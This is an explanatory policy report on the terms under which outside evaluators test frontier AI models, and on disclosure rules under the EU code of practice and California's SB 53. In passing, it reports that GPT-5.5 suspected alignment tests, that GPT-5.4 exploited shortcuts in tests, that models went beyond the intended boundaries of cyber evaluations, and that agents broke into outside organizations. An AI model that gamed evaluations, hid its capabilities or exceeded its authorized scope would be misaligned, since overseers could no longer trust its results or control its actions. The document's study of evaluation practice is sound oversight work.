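# Public Disclosure of the Terms on Which Outside Evaluators Test AI Models

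## What access terms are and how they change the meaning of a test

An external evaluation of an AI model is a test of the model, or a review of its developer's safety claims, by a person or organization outside the company that built it. External evaluators mostly work on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. They look for a few severe dangers, chiefly that a model could help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, is skilled at cyberattacks, or tends to deceive the people overseeing it. The developer usually mentions the results in a system card, the document it publishes with a new model to describe the model's tests, risks and safeguards.

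A statement that outsiders tested a model before release can mean that they spent a month with a version that refuses nothing, or a few days with the version that customers were about to get. The access terms of an evaluation specify these conditions: which versions of the model the evaluator received, what information, time and resources came with them, and what the evaluator may publish. An access statement is an account of those terms published by the developer or the evaluator. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the parties almost always settle the terms in one-off confidential contracts, which regulators and the public rarely see.

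Four questions bring out the terms of any evaluation:

1. Who tested?
2. With what access?
3. For how long?
4. With what permitted disclosure? That is, what does the agreement let the evaluator publish, and who may review, redact or block it?

### Who tests, and how an evaluation runs

The field of outside evaluators is small. METR, a nonprofit, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete on its own, and also reviews developers' risk assessments. Apollo Research tests for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. SecureBio works on biological risk, and the company Irregular works on cybersecurity. Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. Large general firms have also begun to do this work. Anthropic,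 which makes the Claude models, listed the consultancy Accenture among its evaluators in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

Who tested a model matters because evaluators mostly work at the developer's invitation. Safety testing depends on companies voluntarily cooperating with outsiders, as Axios noted in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). An evaluator who publishes an unwelcome finding may not get access to the next model, which Brundage and colleagues see as an implicit pressure to soften conclusions. Some evaluators also have a financial tie to the developer. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, offers all its evaluators payment or subsidised use of its models. It says that payment never depends on the result, and some evaluators decline it.

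That detail comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which also describes how an engagement runs. The evaluator first signs a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI then provides the model, by default in the form intended for the public, and gives more access when it judges that the evaluation needs it. For GPT-5, it gave outside teams early checkpoints (snapshots of the model from before release) and a selection of its own test results. Teams working on cybersecurity and biology could test the model with and without safeguards. The evaluators write up their tests, and OpenAI reviews the text. A summary goes into the system card, and some evaluators also publish a longer report.

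Some evaluators review a developer's tests without running any themselves. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it tested how dangerous a malicious user could make the model by training it further. Few outsiders had the infrastructure to repeat that experiment, so OpenAI asked them to criticise its methods and results over several weeks, and it changed the procedure in response. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, similarly distinguishes confirming a developer's own work from testing a model by independent methods, and the two require different access. Replicating a result may require a near-identical model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, while an evaluator using its own methods can often manage with a representative version of the model and existing documentation.

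### What the evaluator can see

The usual terms for access describe how much of a model an evaluator can see. With black-box access, the evaluator sends the model inputs and reads its outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. White-box access gives a full view of the internals, including the activations, the numerical values the network computes as it runs. Deeper access supports firmer conclusions. For instance, an evaluator who can read probabilities can directly estimate how likely a harmful answer is, whereas one with black-box access would have to sample the model many times and count the harmful answers.

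The labels are not fully settled. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) appeared in the same month as the scheme by Brundage and colleagues, and the two schemes classify several important items differently. Brundage and colleagues also have an "outside-the-box" category for material such as training data, documentation and special model versions.

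| What the evaluator receives | Charnock and colleagues | Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Raw chain of thought | Black-box | Grey-box |
| Helpful-only model | Black-box | Outside-the-box |
| Further training on the evaluator's own data | Grey-box | Outside-the-box |
| Output probabilities | Grey-box | Grey-box |
| Full activations | White-box | White-box |

So "black-box access" in a system card could mean the ordinary product, or it could mean a version without refusals and with all its reasoning on display. Readers need the items themselves. (Both groups also propose graded levels, a matter for the discussion of reporting standards.)

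A helpful-only model, sometimes called "railfree", is a version with few or no safeguards, so it answers harmful requests. Evaluators use it to tell whether a model fails a task because it is unable to do it or because it refuses. Developers also use classifiers, which are filters separate from the model that block dangerous inputs or outputs, and an evaluator may need those switched off as well.

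The raw chain of thought is the model's full written reasoning; ordinary users see at most a summary of it. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 questions in a setting where high scores appeared likely to trigger the removal of its knowledge or block its release. The model answered correctly anyway, which suggests that it was not underperforming on purpose (sandbagging). But its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of those samples, and in none of the samples in the comparison condition. Without the raw reasoning, Apollo would have seen the correct answers but not the signs of suspicion that make them less reassuring.

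Access also includes the resources available for a test. When UK AISI raised the budget in a simulated hacking exercise from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), performance rose by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget tried. A score from the smaller budget would have been accurate for that budget but would have understated what a well-funded attacker could achieve.

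### How long, and when

Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators rarely have more than a few weeks and often have only days. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with the 20 business days that the EU code of practice treats as adequate for most evaluations. They argue that in three weeks or less, evaluators can find obvious weaknesses with existing tools but usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones. A longer window causes delay, and the developer may keep changing the model during it, so the version tested may differ from the one released.

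The timing of the testing window matters as well as its length. Until recently, outsiders often tested the final checkpoint shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues against relying on this because some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before its public release. This is the reasoning for embedded assessments, in which outsiders work inside the developer with access close to that of its own staff. Even a well-timed test has limits. UK AISI wrote in 2024 that the science was too young for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe, and described the results of such evaluations as a snapshot.

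### What the evaluator may publish

Contracts differ most in who has final say over the report. A review right lets the developer read and comment on a draft, while an approval right lets it stop publication. Readers may not be able to tell from a published report which right the developer had, because an evaluator who agreed on changes with the developer and one who needed its permission may publish much the same document. The difference matters when a developer uses an approval right to block a report, which the public then never sees.

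OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements that require the evaluator to submit publications for "review and approval in writing". They define confidential information to include the evaluator's own work product, the outputs of any model version still unreleased on the proposed publication date, and the terms of the agreement itself. Under that wording, an evaluator needs OpenAI's consent to publish a full access statement, or to quote a helpful-only model even after the ordinary version is released. Another, looser excerpt lets confidentiality lapse two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets.

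Redaction, the removal of information from a report before publication, is milder than refusal, and evaluators can disclose that it happened. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR listed the non-public evidence behind its judgement of an Anthropic risk report, including a version that contained five passages Anthropic had cut from the public text. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* begins with the dates of the assessment window and a statement that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. Readers still cannot see the redacted material, but they know that someone outside the company has looked at it.

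### A worked example

The following case is invented. An evaluator sets a model a dangerous task 30 times and sees no successes. This does not show that the success rate is zero. If the model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of 30 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^30. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

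*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

The test is therefore compatible with a success rate of up to about 10%. Now suppose that safeguards refused 24 of the attempts. Only six tested the capability, and the bound becomes:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 0.393

The second bound is about 39% per try. Someone with five tries at the task would have up to a 39% chance of succeeding at least once under the first bound, and up to a 92% chance under the second. The same published sentence, "no successes were observed", is true in both cases.

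The lower figure is still fair if the claim concerns the product with its safeguards on, because a refusal is then a success for the safeguards and all 30 attempts count. But it holds only for the kind of prompting the evaluator used. An attacker who gets around the safeguards can use the model's underlying capability, and six attempts provide little evidence about that. OpenAI recommends that evaluators state which kind of claim they are testing and how many samples were compromised by refusals. In this example, a reader would need only the number of compromised samples to work out the right bound.

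Different access terms would have changed the test. With a helpful-only model, the evaluator could have used all 30 attempts. With the raw chain of thought, it could have checked whether the six failures were genuine. More time would also have helped, though lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 clean attempts, which are hard to fit into a week if each one is long.

Missing detail can also make a model look more capable than it is. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours, meaning that the model could complete, at a set reliability, tasks that would take a person that long. Human reviewers then found that some of its successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tests, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours without those successes.

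### Why developers keep some terms confidential

Security is one of the real reasons developers have for secrecy. Details of how safeguards work, or of an attack that beat them, would help future attackers, and a helpful-only model is dangerous if people who would misuse it get access. Testing such versions can go wrong even among trusted parties. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that its models had gone beyond the intended boundaries of two outside cyber evaluations, one by UK AISI and one by Irregular, both run with reduced safeguards.

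Companies also want to protect trade secrets. Anthropic gives computing and training information as examples of what it will not publish. Even fairly modest access raises this concern. Charnock and colleagues note that output probabilities can let an evaluator work out a model's size and architecture, and that people who test for several companies may carry know-how between them. Test content can also be hazardous, since a full transcript of a biology evaluation might name specific pathogens. The Frontier Model Forum therefore favours giving assessors only the minimum information they need, under confidentiality agreements.

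Brundage and colleagues accept that such reasons exist but think they are far from explaining all the gaps in current reporting. The worked example supports this view. The reasons apply most strongly to the content of a test and the design of a model, and much less to the terms. Publishing a count of refusals, for example, would not reveal a pathogen or a model's architecture. Some terms are more sensitive. The dates of a testing window may hint at a release schedule, and a list of the versions supplied may reveal an unannounced model, but a developer could usually publish these after the release.

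## The EU code of practice: full terms for the regulator, a summary for the public

The Safety and Security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers most of the access terms for outside testing. A developer that has signed the chapter must tell the European AI Office, part of the European Commission, which outsiders tested a model and what access they had. The most the developer has to publish is a summary, which can leave out both.

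### Legal standing and enforcement

Following the code is one way to comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The Act places extra duties on companies that offer general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most advanced models on the European market. It presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). Article 55 requires these companies to assess and reduce the risks but leaves much of the method unspecified, and the code provides that detail.

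The European Commission published the code on 10 July 2025. On its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission describes the code as voluntary and confirms that it is adequate for demonstrating compliance with the AI Act. Signatories can expect less paperwork and more legal certainty. Companies that do not sign must still comply with the Act and demonstrate this by other means, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

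In September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta rejected the code in July 2025 (Outlook Business, 2025) and is not on the list. Many of the other signatories are small firms. The safety chapter is optional for companies that neither have nor plan a model with systemic risk, and the list does not show which of these firms signed it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares eight leading developers. Four of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI) have committed to the chapter, while Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have not.

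The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone for another year, as Soares (2026) noted in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Those powers began on 2 August 2026. A set of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed other parts of the Act but did not change the date for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives new dates of December 2027 and August 2028 for rules on high-risk AI systems. The Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

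Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission was asking how much access developers give to external evaluators and what they do with outside safety recommendations. These questions went to some developers of the most advanced models, and separate questions about copyright went to more than 30 companies, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. A company that ignores a request can receive a second one, and then a fine if it still does not answer.

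In October, Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients of the requests. Agents built on their models had broken into outside organizations over the summer, and the AI Office had found the documents both companies volunteered insufficient. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays this report and adds that some lawyers think the Act's exemption for research puts testing beyond its reach. If they are right, the AI Office may have trouble enforcing the parts of the code that concern models still being tested. A request is also only a preliminary step, and it reveals little about what access the AI Office will accept as adequate.

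### When the code requires an outside evaluation

An early draft of the code called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" by both the AI Office and third parties, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. The final version, available in full as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, leaves this testing to external evaluators. Under Appendix 3.5, with two exceptions, signatories must ensure that qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model for each systemic risk, in addition to the company's own tests.

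One exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one for the risk in question. To qualify, the developer must foresee no materially different way for the harm to occur. The new model must also score no higher than the old one on light benchmarks of general and risk-specific ability, though the developer may disregard small gains that do not materially raise the risk. No known difference may make the new model materially more dangerous. A flagship model that clearly outperforms its predecessor should fail this test, while a smaller and cheaper version of an existing model will often pass.

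The weak point is which earlier models qualify. The earlier model can be one that has been through the code's full assessment, but it can also be any model that was on the market before the chapter was published, provided the developer knows its characteristics well and has no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. A developer could therefore skip outside testing of a new model by comparing it with an old one that no outsider had tested either.

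The other exception applies when a developer looks for a qualified evaluator and fails to appoint one. The developer must have started the search early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable. The code does not specify how large that allowance should be. It also does not address searches that fail because evaluators reject the contract over a term such as an approval right, which could well happen because the field is small.

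To be adequately qualified, evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models, and proper information security. They must also agree to protect commercially confidential information if they need access to it. The glossary defines "independent external" as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and being free from its control "in reaching conclusions and/or making recommendations". This would probably rule out a contract that let the developer dictate findings. It less clearly rules out one that let the developer approve publication, because an evaluator can reach its conclusions freely and still be unable to publish them.

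The code also does not specify how much income from a developer makes an evaluator financially dependent. The AI Office was still working on this in the summer of 2026, when the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop, planned for July, on the independence and qualifications that external evaluators should have. The Commission has already adopted a more specific rule for experts who test models on its own behalf. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires it, when assessing their independence, to consider any contract they have had with the developer or any other AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically exclude an expert. But if the AI Office applied the same rule to the code, it would have to examine the contracts of nearly every established evaluator,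 since most of them work under contract with developers.

The code ties the duty to bring in outside evaluators to a model's release. Signatories must carry out the full assessment at least before they place a model on the market, and must normally update it every six months for their most capable models. They also run lighter tests during development, but these do not have to meet the standards for external evaluation, so the code does little about the risks of internal use that worry Apollo Research.

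### What the evaluator must receive

External evaluators are entitled to adequate access, information, time and other resources. Appendix 3.4 spells these out in a single list that also applies to the developer's own testing teams:

- **Access:** as appropriate, the model's activations, gradients (which show how changes inside the model would affect its output), logits (the raw scores behind its output probabilities) and chains of thought, as well as the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model.
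- **Information:** as appropriate, the model's specifications, including its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation), relevant training data, test sets and past results.
- **Time:** enough to design, debug, run and analyse the tests. The code gives at least 20 business days as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods.
- **Other resources:** enough computing power for long and repeated runs, enough staff, and engineering help, including help to find bugs or refusals that make a model look less capable than it is.

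In the worked example above, help with refusals would have let the evaluator repeat the 24 blocked attempts on a version without safeguards.

Much depends on the words "as appropriate". The glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing systemic risk, so a developer cannot withhold something just because sharing it is inconvenient. But the definition does not settle whether, for example, a test for biological risk needs access to the model's activations. Charnock and colleagues have proposed three access levels, AL1 to AL3, to make "adequate access" more definite. The figure of 20 business days is also flexible. A developer that allows five days does not automatically break the code, but it should be able to explain why five were enough for that risk and method. Anthropic would need to give such an explanation for the short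 time Apollo and UK AISI had with Claude Sonnet 4.5 if it relied on their tests to meet the requirement.

Appendix 3.5 also protects the test by forbidding developers to store or analyse an evaluator's inputs and outputs without express permission. It does not give the evaluator any right to publish.

Researchers who study a model after its release get much better terms. Under Measure 3.5, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its chains of thought, and the matching version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories must publish their criteria for choosing these evaluators and may not retaliate against them for testing or for publishing findings, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules, such as not misusing user data and using the company's procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities. That procedure may not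 delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after the company learns of the findings, except in unusual cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk.

An evaluator that finds a problem after the release can therefore normally publish within about six weeks. If it finds the problem before the release, it has only the rights in its contract, which may require the developer's written approval to publish, as OpenAI's excerpts do. Some difference is reasonable because early publication could reveal an unreleased product, but that reason largely disappears on release day. The code could have applied the 30-day limit to these findings from then on.

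### What the developer must tell the AI Office

Signatories prepare a Model Report for the AI Office before placing a model on the market. Three of the measures on the report's contents concern outside testing.

Measure 7.2 requires the developer to justify its view that the risks are acceptable and to describe how it decided to go ahead. Under point 3, this description must cover whether and how input from external evaluators informed the decision. A developer can report that the input had no influence, but if it cites an outside test as evidence of care, it must also tell the AI Office what difference the test made.

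Point 1(g) of Measure 7.3 requires the developer to describe the access and other resources it gave to its internal testing teams and to external evaluators. The AI Office can compare the two and may learn more from the comparison than from either description alone. If the company's own team had a helpful-only model for two months and the outsiders had the public version for a week, the report should show it. The developer can instead have the evaluators send their part of the information directly to the AI Office at the same time. The regulator then gets an account from the people who did the work, but only if the developer chooses that route. The code does not require both accounts, so the AI Office may be unable to check one against the other.

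Measure 7.3 also requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Even five can reveal a serious refusal problem. In the worked example, the chance that five samples drawn at random from the 30 attempts would include no refusal is about 1 in 24,000. If the safeguards had blocked only three attempts, five samples would miss all three 57% of the time, but this would matter little because the upper bound on the success rate would rise only from about 9.5% to 10.5%. For an external evaluation, though, the developer may have no samples to provide, because it needs the evaluator's permission to store them.

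Measure 7.4 deals with the evaluators' reports. The developer must:

1. provide any available reports from external evaluators, as far as confidentiality obligations allow and in a way that leaves the evaluators in control of publishing their findings;
2. explain its choice of evaluator by reference to the qualification criteria; and
3. if no outsider took part, justify this under one of the two exceptions.

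The first item is less firm than the others. Developers write many of the confidentiality obligations themselves, and it is unclear whether a report counts as "available" if the developer has refused to let the evaluator publish it. The AI Office could presumably demand such a report under its own powers, but it would first have to know the report existed.

The Model Report covers the first two of the four questions about an evaluation, who tested the model and with what access. It should also cover the third, because Appendix 3.5 mentions time among the resources that evaluators receive. But these measures don't require a developer to describe what its contracts allow evaluators to publish, so even the regulator might not learn whether the developer had a review right or an approval right.

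### What reaches the public, and when

The developer must give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. Under Measure 7.7 the developer may not redact the report unless national security law requires it. If the AI Office considers that the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send the report up to 15 business days late, but must supply an interim report with the information in Measures 7.2 and 7.5, the second of which covers changes in the wider risk landscape. The interim report can omit everything in Measures 7.3 and 7.4, so for up to three weeks after a release the regulator may know that outside testing influenced the decision to release the model, but not who the testers were or what access they had.

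Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish a summarised version of the Model Report "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They may remove material to protect sensitive commercial information or to keep safeguards effective. The summary must describe the risk assessment results and the safeguards at a high level. Signatories need not publish a summary for a "similarly safe or safer" model.

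| Information about outside testing | Full Model Report | Interim report | Public summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of evaluator, or reasons for having none | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Access and resources provided | Required, from the developer or the evaluator | Not required | Not required |
| Evaluators' reports | Required if available, subject to confidentiality | Not required | Not required |
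| Effect on the decision to proceed | Required | Required | Not required |
| What the evaluator may publish | Not required | Not required | Not required |

A generous reading of the measure would require more than this. Under the glossary, any list introduced by "including" is a minimum, and under the recitals, the whole chapter should be interpreted in light of its aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. If outsiders cannot judge a safety claim without knowing how long the evaluators had, publishing the length of the test is arguably "necessary to assess" the risk. But the developer makes that judgement first, and a developer that publishes only the two high-level descriptions can easily defend that choice from the text.

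The chapter also provides no template for the summaries and no central register of them. A signatory could publish its summary separately or include it in a system card, where the company would decide what, if anything, to say about access. Outsiders who cannot find a summary therefore cannot easily tell whether the company neglected its duty, decided that no summary was necessary, or classed the model as similarly safe.

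### Should the terms go only to the regulator?

There is a reasonable case for reporting in confidence. A regulator can receive an unredacted report because it must protect the contents, and the code's recitals place the information under the confidentiality rules in Article 78 of the AI Act. If the same report had to be public, developers would write it more cautiously and the AI Office would learn less. A detailed public account of which model internals an evaluator could reach, and how, might also help an intruder. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box*, support giving evaluators access to a model's internals, but describe the threats that remote access creates and the safeguards needed to protect both evaluators and the developer's data.

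Unlike public readers, the regulator can also test the model itself, so it does not have to take a developer's account of outside testing on trust. Under the European Commission's implementing regulation, it can ask for any level of access that the developer's employees have, including the weights and source code, and it can order the developer to switch off logging that would record what the regulator's testers do. Few private evaluators could negotiate such terms. If the AI Office used these powers often, the public might not need to know how long an earlier evaluator had to test a model.

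The AI Office probably cannot do so often. In June 2026, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The experts who chaired the drafting of the chapter recommended 100 for the safety unit alone when they finished in 2025. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. With a staff of this size, the AI Office would benefit from outside readers who could notice that a test was too short or used the wrong version of a model, which they can only do if the terms are public.

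Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, raises a different objection, which would apply even if the regulator were well staffed. Developers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and these choices shape the results that the AI Office receives. Martino Lena argues that developers do not have to disclose them as decisions, and proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. This slightly overstates the problem for signatories, since Measure 10.1 requires them to keep track of key decisions in their risk assessments and to provide this information on request. But the AI Office has to ask for it, and the public never sees it. Access terms would fit well in the proposed taxonomy. A developer can state the length of a test and the model version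 supplied in a line or two, without committing itself to the same choices next time.

Business customers, governments outside the EU and other evaluators also rely on claims about outside testing, but the full terms go only to the AI Office. Evaluators could ask for better terms if they knew what their peers had received. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in 2025 that the chapter might shape expectations of frontier developers around the world. If it does, the practice of leaving access terms out of public summaries could also spread.

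Some tests need far less time than others, and a ranking by testing days would hide that difference. Developers might therefore object that the public would misread the terms. The concern is fair, but it supports publishing the method alongside the duration rather than withholding both.

On balance, most of a Model Report can stay confidential, but the basic terms of outside testing belong in the public summary. It could name the evaluator, list the versions supplied, give the number of working days, and state whether the developer had a review right or an approval right. None of this would require describing the interface that an intruder might exploit. Measure 10.2 already lets developers remove sensitive details, so they could still withhold an item in the rare case where it revealed any. The change would add a sentence or two to the code. The drafting chairs recommended regular reviews,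 for example every two years, and on that schedule the first would fall in mid-2027.

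## California's SB 53 and the state laws in Illinois and New York

California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish a transparency report each time they release a frontier model, and the report must summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". New York and Illinois have since adopted the same requirement. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have made developers publish how long evaluators had, how much access they received and what they were not free to disclose, but lawmakers removed that clause before passing the bill.

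### Who must report, and when

SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text. The Act applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The count includes operations used for later fine-tuning and other material changes. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large developers have to report on outside evaluators. Smaller ones publish basic facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses.

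The transparency report is due by the time the developer deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. A system card that contains the required information counts as the report. Deploying a model means making it available to third parties, unless the main purpose is for them to develop or evaluate it, so neither sending a model to an evaluator nor using it inside the company triggers a report. Large developers send summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months. These summaries stay confidential, and the Act does not require them to mention outside evaluators.

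Large developers must also publish a "frontier AI framework", a document on how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework has to describe how the developer approaches "using third parties" to assess these risks and the safeguards against them, but it does not have to commit the developer to using any. A company could still comply with the Act if it wrote in its framework that it relies on its own staff and reported no outside involvement for each new model. The EU code would not normally allow this.

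A framework can still create firmer duties than the Act, because the developer must comply with what it has written. If a company promised in its framework to give evaluators a helpful-only model for 20 working days, giving them less would break the law. Its transparency report would also have to summarise the steps it took to keep the promise. These duties give developers a reason to keep their commitments to evaluators vague. Developers can also rewrite the framework, provided they publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

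### How much does "extent" cover?

On a narrow reading of SB 53, a system card would need only a sentence like this invented one: "Two outside organizations took part in our assessments of biological and cyber risk." It shows how much of the risk assessment involved outsiders, and a summary need not go further. A bare statement that "external experts tested the model" would probably still fall short, since it shows that outsiders were involved but not how much.

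On a broader reading, a summary that omits both the evaluators' access and their time leaves out much of the "extent" of their involvement, because both affect how deep it is. Parts of AGORA's text support this reading. The Act is to be "liberally construed to effectuate its purposes", and the legislature found that not all developers were reporting consistently and sufficiently. It called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", which is hard to achieve if each company decides for itself what "extent" means.

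Even the broad reading does not cover all four questions about an evaluation. An evaluator's name does not show how involved it was, so a developer could describe it only as "a nonprofit that specialises in biological risk". Publication terms are even further from the wording, because a developer's right to block a report affects what the public learns but hardly changes the evaluator's involvement in the assessment.

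The clause also does not specify what the evaluators must have been involved in. It follows a duty to summarise the risk assessments that the developer carried out under its framework, so it most naturally refers to those assessments. If so, a developer could leave out an outside test that its framework does not cover.

### The clause that lawmakers removed

The drafting history favours the narrow reading. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, describes a bill with much more detailed requirements. For any outside assessor under contract, the developer would have had to publish:

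- the "time and extent of predeployment access";
- whether the assessor was independent;
- any constraints the developer placed on the assessment; and
- any constraints on what the assessor could disclose to the public or to government officials.

The developer would also have had to publish the results of these outside assessments and explain in its safety protocol how far external parties could reproduce its own assessments. The list would in effect have made an access statement a legal requirement, although it did not explicitly require the assessor's name.

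By the hearing on 11 September, the clause had been removed and the bill had its present wording. The committee's second analysis, prepared for that hearing and also titled *SB 53* (2025), does not explain this deletion, but it lists "simplifying disclosure requirements" among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. It also reprints a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, who still opposed the bill but welcomed the reduced level of detail and the move to summaries in transparency reports.

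Courts often treat the removal of a specific requirement as a sign that the legislature did not mean to impose it. A supporter of the broad reading could reply that lawmakers replaced a list with a general word that can still include the listed items. The July draft itself used "extent" to describe access. But the opponents wanted less detail and lawmakers amended the bill accordingly, so a court would more likely adopt the narrow reading.

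| Question | July 2025 draft | Enacted text, narrow reading | Enacted text, broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tested? | Whether the assessor was independent | How many outsiders, or which assessments they joined | The same, perhaps with the type of evaluator |
| With what access? | Extent of access and constraints on the assessment | Not required | General description |
| For how long? | Required | Not required | General description |
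| With what permitted disclosure? | Constraints on disclosure to the public or officials | Not required | Probably not required |

Developers remain free to publish more. The Act encourages disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice, but expressly does not require them.

### Redactions, false statements and penalties

A developer may redact its transparency report where necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must then describe the character of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. These rules apply only to information that was in the original report, so a developer that never writes down the length of a test has no redaction to justify. On the narrow reading, it is therefore easier to omit the access terms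 than to include and redact them.

The Act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or the developer's management of it, and bars large developers from misleading the public about their compliance with their own frameworks. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A company that gave one evaluator two days with the public version might break the law if it advertised "extensive independent testing", but almost certainly would not if it reported "some external testing".

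SB 53 sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, compared with 3% under the EU's AI Act. The penalty section covers only large developers, so a smaller company that made a false statement about catastrophic risk would break SB 53 without facing a fine under it.

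Under the July amendments, a developer that unknowingly broke the rules without endangering anyone would have paid at most $10,000, and nothing if it corrected a first violation within 30 days. Repeated and knowing violations that created a risk of death could have cost $10 million each. In September lawmakers replaced this scale with the single $1 million maximum, which lowered the penalty for the worst conduct but raised the possible penalty for an inadequate transparency report. The Chamber of Commerce and its allies called $1 million excessive for what might be a paperwork error and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations.

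SB 53 gives no state agency the power to define "extent" by regulation. The Office of Emergency Services can make rules recognising equivalent federal standards, but only for reporting safety incidents. A binding interpretation would have to come from new legislation or from a court, in a case brought by the Attorney General. The first annual reports under the Act, due around 1 January 2027, will cover safety incidents, whistleblowers and the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer", but none has to address outside evaluation.

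The Attorney General would also need evidence, and the best witness is often the evaluator. The committee's July analysis describes a provision that would have barred developers from using contracts to stop organizations that assess catastrophic risks for them from reporting serious dangers or violations of the Act to the Attorney General or a federal authority. The bill's whistleblower protections also covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on catastrophic risk. The enacted law protects only a developer's employees who are responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents. According to the September analysis, outside testers and auditors have no protection under these provisions. An evaluator that reads a misleading account of its work in a system card must therefore first check whether its confidentiality agreement lets it complain to the state.

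### From California's dropped audit to the one in Illinois

California's SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill than SB 53, would have required outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. He then appointed a working group of experts, who called third-party risk assessment essential in their final report in June 2025. In July, a legislative committee added an annual audit requirement to SB 53. It set the start date at 2030 because there were few qualified auditors and the market needed time to grow.

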